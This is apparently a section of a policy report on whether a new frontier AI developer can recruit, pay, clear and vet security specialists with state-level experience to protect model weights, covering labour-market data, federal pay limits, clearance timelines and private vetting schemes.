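Economists define a shortage as a situation in which employers want to hire more people at the going wage than they can find. The usual signs are rising pay and jobs that stay unfilled, but an unfilled job is weak evidence by itself because the employer may be offering too little.

Libicki and colleagues used this reasoning to explain the American market after 2007, when cyberattacks on Estonia and Chinese intrusions into the Pentagon alarmed employers. Demand jumped, but training takes years, so pay rose sharply while the number of professionals grew slowly. The researchers expected higher pay to attract newcomers and then to fall somewhat. Governments could not raise salaries as freely, so their jobs were more likely to stay vacant for a long time.

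Their interviews found that employers struggled mainly to hire from roughly the top 1 to 5 per cent of the workforce, those who could detect advanced persistent threats or find the hidden flaws that let them in. In 2014 such people could often earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, when the average professional earned about $80,000. The higher pay is consistent with a shortage at the top, but some of it went to people who could also manage a team or persuade executives to spend money on security. The NSA reported that fewer than 1 per cent of its posts stayed vacant for long, but it recruited mostly beginners and trained them for up to three years. An employer that trained its own specialists could therefore have few vacancies even if such people were rare.

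The study is based on interviews with only 14 organisations and experts, five of them parts of the US government. It also suggests that publicity about hacking, as well as hacking itself, may have driven up demand. Its general forecast, that the difficulty would largely solve itself as more people trained, looks reasonable today for ordinary security jobs.

CyberSN's count for January to September 2026 was 26 per cent lower than a year earlier and the lowest for those months since its series began in 2023. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, noted that 2025 was unusually strong and that the fall from 2024 was only about 4 per cent. Even that smaller fall is hard to reconcile with a general and worsening shortage. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 36 per cent of participants reported budget cuts and 24 per cent reported layoffs in security. Asked why their teams lacked skills, 30 per cent said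 they could not find the right people and 29 per cent said they lacked the budget to hire enough of them.

Demand for security staff in the G7 countries grew by 9.5 per cent in the six months to March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*. This conflicts with CyberSN's figures, perhaps partly because they cover different countries and months. Employers have also become choosier. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports growth of 65 per cent in senior roles and 5.9 per cent in junior ones. A 2026 SANS Institute survey of almost 1,000 people found that a lack of skills had overtaken a lack of staff as the main complaint, although SANS sells security training and has an interest in that finding.

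The advertising figures for the jobs closest to state-level work are mixed. Zorz reports that advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled to about 2,400, while those for penetration testers, who break into clients' systems to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half. CyberSN also recorded a 12 per cent drop in red-team advertisements between the second and third quarters of 2026. If offensive specialists of every kind were scarce, employers would probably advertise for more of them. But commercial testers mostly imitate criminals rather than intelligence services, and companies may recruit former intelligence officers through personal contacts without advertising.

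Military vacancies are more informative, because the military cannot easily raise pay to fill a post. Among organisations aligned with Cyber Command, GAO found that the most understaffed had filled only 46 of its 113 posts, while the most overstaffed had 144 people for 86 posts.

None of these sources reports how much people with experience of state operations are paid or how long they take to hire, which would be direct evidence of whether they are scarce. The entrant can collect some of this evidence itself. If it raises its offer for a counterintelligence post by half and still has no suitable candidate after six months, there are probably too few qualified people, but if three good candidates apply within a week, the original salary was too low.

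## Hiring against large AI companies and governments

Most of the specialists a new developer wants already have jobs, and those who have just left one may have several offers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all look for people who understand state attackers. Outsiders can only follow individual job changes, and the ones they see overrepresent executives because companies announce new executives far more often than new engineers.

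### Who has hired whom

Constantin says OpenAI's recruits from US intelligence include people from the CIA, but names neither the recruits nor their jobs. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's global head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer (CISO), came from the same job at Palantir, according to heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI*. OpenAI has also advertised for a security manager in Washington with experience with intelligence agencies or "special access" programmes, which are classified projects with extra restrictions.

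Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence work in "internal risk" roles, watching the company's own staff. The advertisement for one such job, *Insider Risk Investigator*, lists checking alerts, examining logs and interviewing employees as duties. Applicants should have five to eight years of experience in insider risk, corporate investigations or a similar field. Experience with state attackers or in government helps but is not required, so Anthropic seems willing to fill some of these posts with people who have never worked against a foreign intelligence service.

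Google bought Mandiant, a company of security investigators, for about $5.4 billion in 2022. Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center tracks state hackers. Both teams also protect customers, so only part of their time can go to guarding AI models.

Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that Meta Superintelligence Labs was hiring three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that made security tools for companies' AI systems. These are Meta's best-known recent hires, but they specialize in how attackers manipulate AI agents rather than how an intelligence service gets into a building. The case is still a warning for new developers, because an established one hired a small company's leaders and part of their team at once.

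Several of the well-known people AI companies have recruited do no day-to-day defence, so they would not count towards RAND's ten people with hands-on experience. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt. Such people can help a company reach officials in Washington, reassure customers and perhaps persuade a former subordinate to take a job. A director can also insist that managers listen to the security team.

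There is too little public evidence to show that incumbents have hired nearly all the suitable specialists. If the five companies each employed RAND's minimum of ten, they would need 50 people, about a fifth of the middle estimate of 240 willing specialists with the right technical background. If each wanted 40, they would need 200, leaving only 40 for everyone else.

### Why an incumbent can bid more

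A company should be willing to pay a specialist up to the expected loss he or she prevents, which is the cost of a theft multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose a theft would cost an incumbent $20 billion and an entrant $1 billion, and a specialist lowers the yearly probability of theft by 0.1 percentage points. The specialist is then worth $20 million a year to the incumbent and $1 million to the entrant. Both figures exceed any likely salary, but the incumbent would outbid the entrant if they competed for the same specialist.

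This reasoning changes once the incumbent has a team. Suppose its fifty-first specialist would lower the chance of theft by only 0.005 percentage points, worth $1 million, while the entrant's first would lower it by half a point, worth $5 million. The entrant then has good reason to outbid the incumbent for its own first few specialists, if it has the cash. These numbers are invented, but an entrant could plausibly gain more from a hire wherever the incumbent's team is already large.

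Neither company counts the whole harm, because a stolen model may also damage the developer's customers and its country, and the developer has little commercial reason to pay for preventing that. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. They disclose that some of them work for a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from such spending.

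Incumbents also attract people in other ways. Clint Gibler, who writes the security newsletter tl;dr sec, had long argued for eliminating whole classes of software flaws. Explaining in 2026 why he had joined OpenAI, he wrote that working there made this "feel tractable in a way it never has before". Specialists may also prefer an employer that state hackers certainly attack, because defending it keeps their skills current. Former colleagues matter too, because specialists who cannot discuss their past work in public rely on people who already know it.

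An incumbent gets these attractions almost for free, while an entrant may have to pay a premium to make up for lacking them. Stigler counted this kind of extra cost as a barrier to entry, but nobody has published an estimate of the premium.

### Federal pay and company pay

DCIPS (2026), the personnel system for civilians in US defence intelligence, adds 65 to 80 per cent to the base salaries of certain certified cyber staff, including exploitation analysts and network operators. Among jobs with published pay tables, these are some of the closest to state-level work. The supplement helps most in the middle grades. A grade-13 employee who receives it starts at $154,573, compared with $115,711 for an ordinary grade-13 employee in the Dallas area, according to the US nuclear regulator's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (NRC, 2026).

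However, adjusted basic pay may not exceed $197,200, and a grade-14 operator reaches that limit at the fifth of twelve steps. After that, neither further steps nor promotion to grade 15 raises basic pay. Senior technical staff can earn up to $228,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security's special system for cyber staff normally capped pay at $255,800 when it began, but allowed exceptions, according to FCW's *DHS stands up new excepted service for cyber talent* (2021).

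The company figures below come from job advertisements: the Anthropic post for an investigator and OpenAI's posts for *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*; *Security Engineer, Detection and Response*; and *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* (2025).

| Job | Yearly salary | Equity on top |
|---|---|---|
| Defence intelligence cyber operator, grade 13 | $154,573 to $197,200 | No |
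| Defence intelligence cyber operator, grade 15 | $197,200 | No |
| Senior technical federal employee | Up to $228,000 | No |
| Anthropic, insider-risk investigator | $245,000 to $305,000 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, infrastructure security | $266,000 to $445,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, detection and response | $293,000 to $385,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer in San Francisco, New York or Seattle | $325,000 to $405,000 | Yes |

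The lowest salary for OpenAI's infrastructure post is 35 per cent above the $197,200 limit, and the highest is more than double the limit. Equity could make the gap much wider, while a federal pension and greater job security narrow it a little.

OpenAI does not ask for government experience in any of its three posts, so the salaries reflect what good security engineers earn in general. The Anthropic post is the only one of the four that mentions work on counterintelligence cases, and it pays the least. The advertised salaries therefore show no premium for experience of state operations, although companies may negotiate one privately. Salaries are a small part of the problem for a new developer. Ten specialists at twice OpenAI's top infrastructure salary would cost $8.9 million a year, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on computers.

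### The government as a rival employer

Governments keep many specialists despite the pay. *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017), a Reuters report in The Star, says that a little less than 6 per cent of the NSA's roughly 36,000 employees were leaving each year, even though morale was low. Part of the reason may be that a government can lawfully order its staff to break into foreign networks and a private company cannot, so a hacker who enjoys that work has to give it up to join one.

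The federal government is also looking for people who understand AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the government has too few AI security experts to respond to a national crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. The report's interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profit organisations indicated that federal AI teams were small and overstretched and that most of the expertise was elsewhere, including hundreds of researchers at the frontier developers.

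This shortage differs from the one an entrant faces. The government employs many people who understand state hacking but few who understand frontier AI, while AI companies have the opposite problem. The government and these companies compete most directly for the few people who understand both.

Even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and one of them excludes staff from for-profit companies. Candidates may have to sell their stock options to take a short appointment. Pay for temporary experts is also low. *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists a maximum of about $630 a day, while an engineer on $445,000 a year earns about $1,700 per working day.

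Several programmes try to get round these obstacles. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announces a fellowship that places experienced technical and policy people in federal offices on a short timetable. The government's Tech Force, launched in 2025, gives technologists temporary posts, and a 2026 executive order directs the personnel office to hire more cyber staff through it. A presidential memorandum also orders an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of vetted outside experts the government can call on when needed. The institute had recommended a similar reserve corps, with job protection like that of military reservists.

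A reserve could hurt a small company more than a large one. If the government called up two specialists during a crisis, an entrant with ten would lose a fifth of them just when a foreign state might be attacking it, while an incumbent with 50 would lose 4 per cent. The institute expects employers to resist lending people at such moments. Temporary posts help the entrant, though, because it knows roughly when the people in them will be looking for work. Someone who has spent a year in a policy office will have useful contacts but will not have gained hands-on experience of state operations there.

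### What the federal job cuts released

The NSA had met its goal of shedding about 2,000 people by December 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). The cut created a limited opportunity to recruit because it was about the size of one ordinary year's departures, given that the agency's 2017 departure rate implied about 2,100 people left every year. If the agency achieved part of the cut by not replacing people who would have left anyway, even fewer extra specialists came onto the market.

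SOFX reported that the agency aimed its buyouts at senior staff close to retirement so as not to lose newer employees, and repeated a rumour that about 100 senior executives were leaving. Many of these senior staff will have been managers for years, so the assumption that a fifth of the leavers have the right hands-on experience now looks optimistic.

Low morale at the NSA may be a better source of candidates than the staff cuts. Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) describes gaps in leadership, cancelled programmes and repeated resignation offers. Younger operators who had planned to stay might answer a recruiter's message in those conditions. No published figures show how many have done so.

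The cuts went deeper at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises operators of power grids and water systems. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. Most of the early leavers took voluntary buyouts, according to Government Executive (2025), and a former official put the loss at 30 to 40 per cent in some critical areas.

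CISA then decided to end a bonus that added 10 to 25 per cent to the salaries of staff it wanted to keep. The bonus covered nearly half of all employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025), and Cybersecurity Dive put the share in the Cybersecurity Division at more than 70 per cent. CISA planned to stop all payments by 30 September 2026 and move some people to the Department of Homeland Security's special pay system, but staff could not transfer directly. An employee with a $150,000 salary and the full bonus would lose $37,500 a year. Auditors had found that the agency paid the bonus too widely, so receiving it does not prove that a person has rare skills.

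Former CISA staff will probably help the entrant fill the 90 general security posts more than the ten specialist ones. Some will have tracked state hackers through federal networks, but others wrote guidance or worked with local officials. The cuts may also leave fewer experienced people to hire in five or ten years if CISA recruits fewer beginners now.

### Senior people who joined newer companies

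The most interesting move away from an incumbent is Vijay Bolina's. He was CISO of Google DeepMind and had earlier helped organisations defend against state attackers, according to the SANS Institute's *Vijay Bolina*. He left DeepMind in August 2025 according to The Org's *Vijay B*, though this is a careers-site entry and so a weak source for dates. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues listed his affiliation as "Prometheus".

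Bolina did not give a job title or say which Prometheus they meant. It is most likely the company that Jeff Bezos runs with the former Google executive Vik Bajaj, which builds AI for engineering and manufacturing. If so, a newcomer has attracted someone who led security at a frontier developer for more than five years. This does not show that Bolina leads its security team or that any colleagues joined too.

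Prometheus is also unusually rich for a newcomer, having raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion, according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026). It has also recruited from incumbents in other fields. Kyle Kosic, who led the infrastructure behind xAI's Colossus supercomputer, joined from OpenAI (The Decoder, *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI*). The case suggests that an entrant with billions can hire senior people, but it is poor evidence that one with $500 million could.

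Other moves involve less money. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Kichen, the CISO of Fluidstack, a young cloud company, for contributing to their draft standard. They also thank Phil Venables, who left the top security job at Google Cloud and is now a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures. By July 2026 Google Cloud had a new CISO, Chris Betz (Poireault, 2026, *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*). In September Andrew Thompson, Google's head of global signals operations, became a senior vice president at GreyNoise, a much smaller security firm (Smith, 2026, *Andrew Thompson Named GreyNoise Adversary Operations SVP*).

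Large companies cannot keep everyone, but these departures were all senior people, to whom a smaller company can offer a bigger role. A vulnerability researcher who would do the same work at a smaller company has less reason to move.

### What an entrant can offer

The quickest way to build a team may be to hire one respected leader whose former colleagues will follow. The entrant should check where those colleagues come from, because six people from the same NSA office may share one view of how attackers behave. A leader who has worked for both an intelligence agency and a technology company is likely to know a more varied group.

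An entrant has some room to outbid incumbents for specialists who live outside the most expensive cities. OpenAI advertised its insider-threat post at $325,000 to $405,000 in those cities and at $260,000 to $324,000 in its cheapest pay zone. An entrant that paid San Francisco salaries everywhere would beat the lower offer by 25 per cent. This approach suits vulnerability research and writing detection software, but not jobs that require someone to be in a guarded room with the machines.

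An entrant that recruits abroad can draw on former staff of GCHQ and Unit 8200. Prometheus has hired in London and Zurich as well as San Francisco, though its foreign offices may not do security work. Most foreign specialists could not get a US clearance, so the entrant would still need Americans for work involving classified information.

Early equity can make up for a lack of prestige. Suppose an entrant worth $2 billion gives each of its first four specialists 0.25 per cent of the company, earned over four years. Each grant is worth $5 million on paper, or $1.25 million a year, and the founders give up 1 per cent in total. A sceptical candidate who thinks the shares are worth a fifth of what investors paid would value the grant at $250,000 a year. That may still beat an incumbent's offer, but someone with a mortgage may prefer Anthropic's shares, which now have a market price.

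### Legal limits on moving

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, enforces almost no non-compete clauses against employees. This helps a new developer recruit there, but it helps incumbents hire away the developer's staff just as much. British courts enforce such clauses if their length and scope are reasonable, so a specialist in London may have to wait months before starting a new job. Trade-secret law in both places forbids recruits from bringing a former employer's designs with them.

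Federal law bars former US officials for life from representing a new employer before the government on specific matters they personally handled, and bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year or more. Neither rule stops a former NSA engineer from guarding an AI company's servers. Separate restrictions apply to many former intelligence staff who want to give security advice to foreign governments, or to companies that those governments control or largely finance. An entrant whose main investor is a foreign sovereign fund should get legal advice before offering such staff a job.

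The duty of secrecy affects daily work more, because former intelligence staff must protect classified methods for life. A specialist may tell the entrant that a design is weak but not be free to explain how they know, and managers have to decide whether to spend money on that advice.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes post-employment restrictions for the staff with the most access. If established developers adopt these restrictions, the people who know most about protecting model weights could become the hardest for a new developer to hire, unless Californian courts void the restrictions as non-compete clauses.

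### Signs that hiring is failing

An entrant can learn from refusals why its offers fail. It can raise its offer if candidates are choosing an incumbent that pays more. Candidates who choose one that pays less probably want its colleagues, stability or classified work, and a higher salary may not change their minds. The entrant should ask candidates why they refused, which would be more useful than advertising the jobs again.

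A company can also fill more security posts without gaining any specialists with state-level experience. If it cannot find a counterintelligence officer, for example, it may appoint a retired general as an adviser, or rewrite the job so that someone who has only read about state attackers qualifies. An entrant should therefore count specialists with state-level experience separately, by field and former employer, and record how many remain after a year.

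The clearest warning sign is a major decision that comes due before the company has hired a specialist to advise on it. If the company has to sign its data-centre contract in month eight and still has no one to review the storage design, it must delay the contract or pay an outside expert to review it.

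## Getting staff cleared or vetted

An entrant can protect a frontier model without anyone holding a security clearance. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to what the US government gives top-secret information, but not government accreditation. Model weights are normally company property rather than classified information, and a former NSA engineer whose clearance has lapsed can still use their experience, provided they disclose no secrets. The entrant therefore has to decide which few people to put through the government's clearance process and how to vet everyone else.

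### What a clearance gives a company

A clearance lets a person receive the classified information their work requires. For a security team, the main benefit is access to warnings. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has a contact inside a cooling supplier but be unable to tell an uncleared security chief how it knows, or even which supplier it is. Cleared staff can also discuss classified methods with government experts who help test the company's defences. Gekker and colleagues point out that a company without cleared staff also cannot bid for classified contracts.

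The entrant does not need many cleared staff. Five might be enough in a team of 100: the security chief, a deputy, and the heads of detection, counterintelligence and physical security. Even these five could not repeat a classified warning to the uncleared engineers who have to act on it. Agencies can reduce this problem by issuing unclassified versions of their warnings, and clearances become less useful the more often they do so.

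### From sponsor to polygraph

The US clearance process starts with a sponsor. According to RAND's work on federal vetting, an applicant must need classified information for their official duties and have a government agency as a sponsor. A company also needs a sponsor, either an agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, to state that it needs the company for classified work. A new developer has less control over this step than over any other, because an agency has little reason to sponsor a company whose model isn't finished.

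The sponsor's request starts the process for a facility clearance, the government's decision that the company may hold or work with classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles this process for most contractors and also carries out most background investigations. The company has to appoint a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. Both appointees and the most senior manager need personal clearances at the facility's level. If the chief executive has never held a clearance, the company has to wait while the government investigates him or her.

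DCSA also checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must declare any foreign holder of at least 5 per cent of a class of its shares, as well as foreign directors, debts and income. Foreign investment does not disqualify a company. If an investor has a small stake and no right to choose a director, the board may only need to pass a resolution that keeps the investor away from classified work. An investor with a board seat brings tighter conditions, such as outside directors whom the government approves, and one that controls the company may have to hand its votes to cleared US citizens. An entrant that raised its first billion dollars from a foreign sovereign fund could spend months negotiating these conditions.

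The employee then fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally the government's Standard Form 86 (SF-86), and gives fingerprints. The Performance Accountability Council reported that 3.4 per cent of cases were returned in early 2026 for faults such as missing fingerprints, and that each took 12.5 days on average to correct. During the investigation, officials check records and interview people who know the applicant. The subjects include finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, according to Gekker and colleagues. In the last stage, adjudication, officials weigh the findings and decide whether to grant clearance.

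A top-secret clearance may not be enough to see intelligence that could expose its source. Such intelligence is usually classed as sensitive compartmented information, which requires separate approval and, at some agencies, a polygraph test. The warnings an AI company wants most are likely to fall into this category. ClearanceJobs, a US recruitment site for people with clearances, says many candidates wait six months to a year, or longer for top secret, partly because of queues for polygraph tests.

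### What the published waiting times measure

In mid-2026, contractors' employees were waiting an average of 243 days for a first top-secret clearance, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs published.

| Stage | Top secret, days | Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| **Total** | **243** | **197** |

A company is likely to wait much longer than the 60 days that the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives for top-secret investigations. That figure excludes initiation and adjudication, as well as the slowest tenth of cases, which are left out under a method Congress set in 2004. It also covers the whole government. ClearanceJobs explains that the council's averages include a great many military recruits, which makes them a poor guide for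 contractors.

Leaving out the slowest cases can lower an average considerably. If 90 applicants wait 200 days on average and another ten wait 630, the average is 200 days for the fastest 90 per cent and 243 days for all applicants. DCSA's previous figure for contractors, 227 days, covered only the fastest 90 per cent, so the rise to 243 does not prove that clearances have slowed.

An overall average can be well above the typical wait for clearance, because a few very slow cases pull it up. Applicants with debts or foreign ties tend to wait longest. Many AI engineers have family or former colleagues abroad, so an AI company's applicants may well wait longer than average.

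GAO reported in 2024 that the government also lacked reliable information on how far agencies accept each other's clearances. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of workers can start before the final vetting decision, but only about half of the agencies had supplied figures in the previous quarter. Employees who start early still need at least an interim clearance to see top-secret material.

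Waits could grow again because DCSA's backlog of investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Part of the increase came from automated monitoring of clearance holders, which produced more alerts for investigators to resolve.

### Timetables for the entrant and the incumbent

The 200-person entrant that wants to reach SL4 within 24 months would have its senior managers cleared in month 11 and its engineers in month 19 if it needs three months to find a sponsor and each top-secret case takes the average eight months. This timeline assumes that the managers have never held clearances, that the foreign-ownership review finishes while they wait, and that the engineers can apply only after the facility clearance arrives. The incumbent already has a facility clearance and a classified contract.

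| When the engineer can start classified work | Engineer with no clearance | Engineer with a current top-secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant | Month 19 | Month 11 |
| Incumbent | Month 8 | Within days |

The entrant is 11 months behind the incumbent in both columns. Hiring people who already have clearances saves both companies eight months, so the gap stays the same. Extra pay cannot close it either, because the delay comes from the entrant's own status.

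Starting classified work in month 19 leaves five months before the deadline, but a wait for a polygraph or problems over a foreign shareholder could use up that time. The weakest assumption is that finding a sponsor takes three months. If it takes a year, an engineer hired without a clearance can't start classified work until month 28, four months after the deadline.

The entrant can shorten the wait by creating a subsidiary for government work and appointing managers who already hold clearances, as some technology companies have done. If the facility review then took three months, cleared engineers could start in month 6, while an uncleared engineer would start in month 14.

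An employer with a facility clearance can usually revive the eligibility of a recruit from an intelligence agency without a full investigation, provided it does so within two years of the recruit leaving. Someone who joined the entrant in month 2 would still be within that period in month 11. The Performance Accountability Council reports that transfers within the Department of War take up to two days, but it has no comparable figure for the rest of the government. An unresolved alert from the monitoring system can also halt a move, and contractors told DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

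The incumbent's advantage depends on staying in the government's favour. In June 2026 the Department of War wrote that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed the same month, directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, as far as the law permits. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that loses all its classified work eventually loses the grounds for its facility clearance, so even a large developer could have to find a sponsor again.

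Clearance delays matter little for most of the 100 posts, because general engineers can build the monitoring, access controls and weight storage without seeing classified information. The delays would hurt most if the entrant learned only in month 19 that the government distrusted a supplier chosen in month 8.

### Employees who are not US citizens

A US clearance requires citizenship, with rare exceptions that go no higher than the secret level. About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The share who could not get a clearance is lower, because some have since become citizens and others were Americans who studied abroad, but a citizens-only rule would probably still exclude much of the field.

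Export law can affect these employees even where nothing is classified. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A new developer whose lead security engineer was a foreign national could have lost that person's help for more than two weeks and had no one to replace them.

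Just Security recommends a "technology control plan", which sets written rules on who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors and chip makers have used such plans for decades. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their travel and their contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights would be vetted most closely. Some Chinese nationals would still need individual licences and would have to stay away from the controlled work until they received them.

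US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it, so an entrant with no classified work has little basis for hiring only Americans to make vetting easier.

Britain puts more weight on residence. Its Security Check covers regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, the deeper check, covers frequent access to top-secret material. Applicants are usually expected to have lived in the country for about five years for the first and ten for the second. A foreign citizen who has lived there long enough can sometimes pass, although many sensitive posts are reserved for British nationals. Opening a London office would therefore give the entrant more candidates whom a government could vet, but applicants and companies need a sponsor there too.

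### Vetting without the government

The draft SL5 standard replaces government clearances with five private tiers, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the closest a private company can get to government clearances. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, and the company checks the answers against sources it may lawfully use. The requirements then increase with the employee's access.

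| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background check; ordinary confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees; notice of travel; a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring; limits on later employment |

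The company repeats the check every 18 months for staff in the lowest tier and every 13 months for those in the highest. An entrant that had grown to 300 people would carry out between 200 and 277 repeat checks a year, or about four or five a week. It would also have to vet new recruits and rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour sets off a warning, which altogether is enough work for a small permanent office.

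California law limits what that office can do. An employer that orders a background report from an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. According to Just Security, a witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. If a report notes that a candidate's former supervisor has links to a foreign intelligence service, giving the candidate a copy could alert the service that the links have been noticed.

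Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far companies may monitor staff under Californian privacy law or Illinois's law on fingerprints and other biometric data. They also leave open how to give non-citizens and staff in foreign offices an equivalent check. Federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. Incumbents face the same limits but can spread the cost of lawyers and investigators over thousands of employees.

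### Applicants with false identities

Some applicants are not who they claim to be. Amazon has counted nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, about twice as many as a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Applicants use AI to make invented work histories harder to spot. The figure covers suspected cases, and part of the rise may come from better detection. Anthropic also expects more applicants with false identities, according to the stock-market filing that Constantin quotes.

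Screening for fraudulent applicants produces many false alarms. Suppose a new developer receives 5,000 applications, of which five are fraudulent, and uses software that flags 90 per cent of the frauds and 1 per cent of honest applicants. The software will flag four or five frauds and about 50 honest people. A recruiter who rejected everyone flagged would lose good candidates, perhaps including a disproportionate number of immigrants with unusual work histories.

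A better method is to use the software only to decide whom to examine more closely. The entrant can meet every finalist in person to check original documents and hand over the work laptop, and it can call former employers on numbers it has found itself. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean workers who used stolen identities and "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps company computers running so that the worker seems to be in the US. Meeting recruits in person prevents much of this deception, and it adds little work because many of the entrant's security staff must work on site anyway.

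Identity checks do not catch a spy who applies under their own name. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Anthropic warns in its filing that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they are hired. A company therefore has to keep watching for sudden debts, unexplained travel and unusual downloads among people it has already approved.

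### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues list this among the open questions in their draft. Unlike a company, the government can check an applicant against secret records on foreign intelligence services and their contacts, and it can prosecute someone who lies on the form. If a foreign service had persuaded a qualified engineer to apply, a private investigator would probably find nothing against the engineer, but a government investigator might find that the engineer had met a known intelligence officer at a conference, if an agency had recorded the meeting.

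Government vetting also misses some spies. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI spied for Moscow for years while holding top-secret clearances, and Ames passed two polygraph tests during that time. These cases suggest that companies should not rely on background checks alone to protect against insiders, but don't show how many spies the system kept out.

How reliable vetting must be depends on what one employee can do alone. If any of 80 researchers can copy the weights, the company has to judge all 80 correctly. If copying them takes two of 15 custodians, a foreign service must recruit or deceive two people, and a weaker check on each may be tolerable. The draft standard's requirement of two people for critical operations is based on this reasoning. Private vetting with strict access limits looks adequate for an entrant aiming at SL4. There is much less reason for confidence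 at SL5, against a service that can spend years placing several people, and the same uncertainty applies to incumbents.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief, rather than a government inspector, certify its protected rooms. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The assurance would be weakest in a small company whose security chief reports to an executive in a hurry to launch.

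### Proposals for faster clearances and government checks

IFP proposes faster clearances for key people in the AI industry, so that agencies can share classified warnings with them. This would help both kinds of company, but halving investigation time alone would only shorten the average top-secret case from 243 days to about 195. The entrant's uncleared engineers would start classified work in about month 16 instead of month 19, because both they and the managers cleared before them would wait less. Halving adjudication time instead would save somewhat more.

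A route to clearance without a classified contract would help the entrant far more, since it could remove the 11 months before its engineers can apply. The Department of Homeland Security has already sponsored clearances this way for security staff at power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure operators, who read classified material on government premises. If it did the same for five people at each serious AI developer, the entrant's security chief would wait about as long for clearance as the incumbent's.

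Gekker and colleagues suggest helping AI companies obtain and run facility clearances, partly by training more of the security officers who manage them. They also describe a check that uses parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting access to secrets. This check suits the entrant better because it addresses the main weakness of private vetting, requires no classified work, and could cover non-citizens if the government chose to include them. The experts they consulted ranked government-style background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities.

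Some of this vetting would require changes to the law. IFP points to the nuclear industry, where federal rules already require private plant operators to vet staff before letting them into sensitive areas unescorted. Just Security suggests that Congress could override state disclosure rules for a narrow set of AI jobs, or that the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. An innocent employee might then lose a job without learning why, so there would have to be some form of appeal. Gekker and colleagues warn that heavy vetting can also slow research and put off talented recruits.

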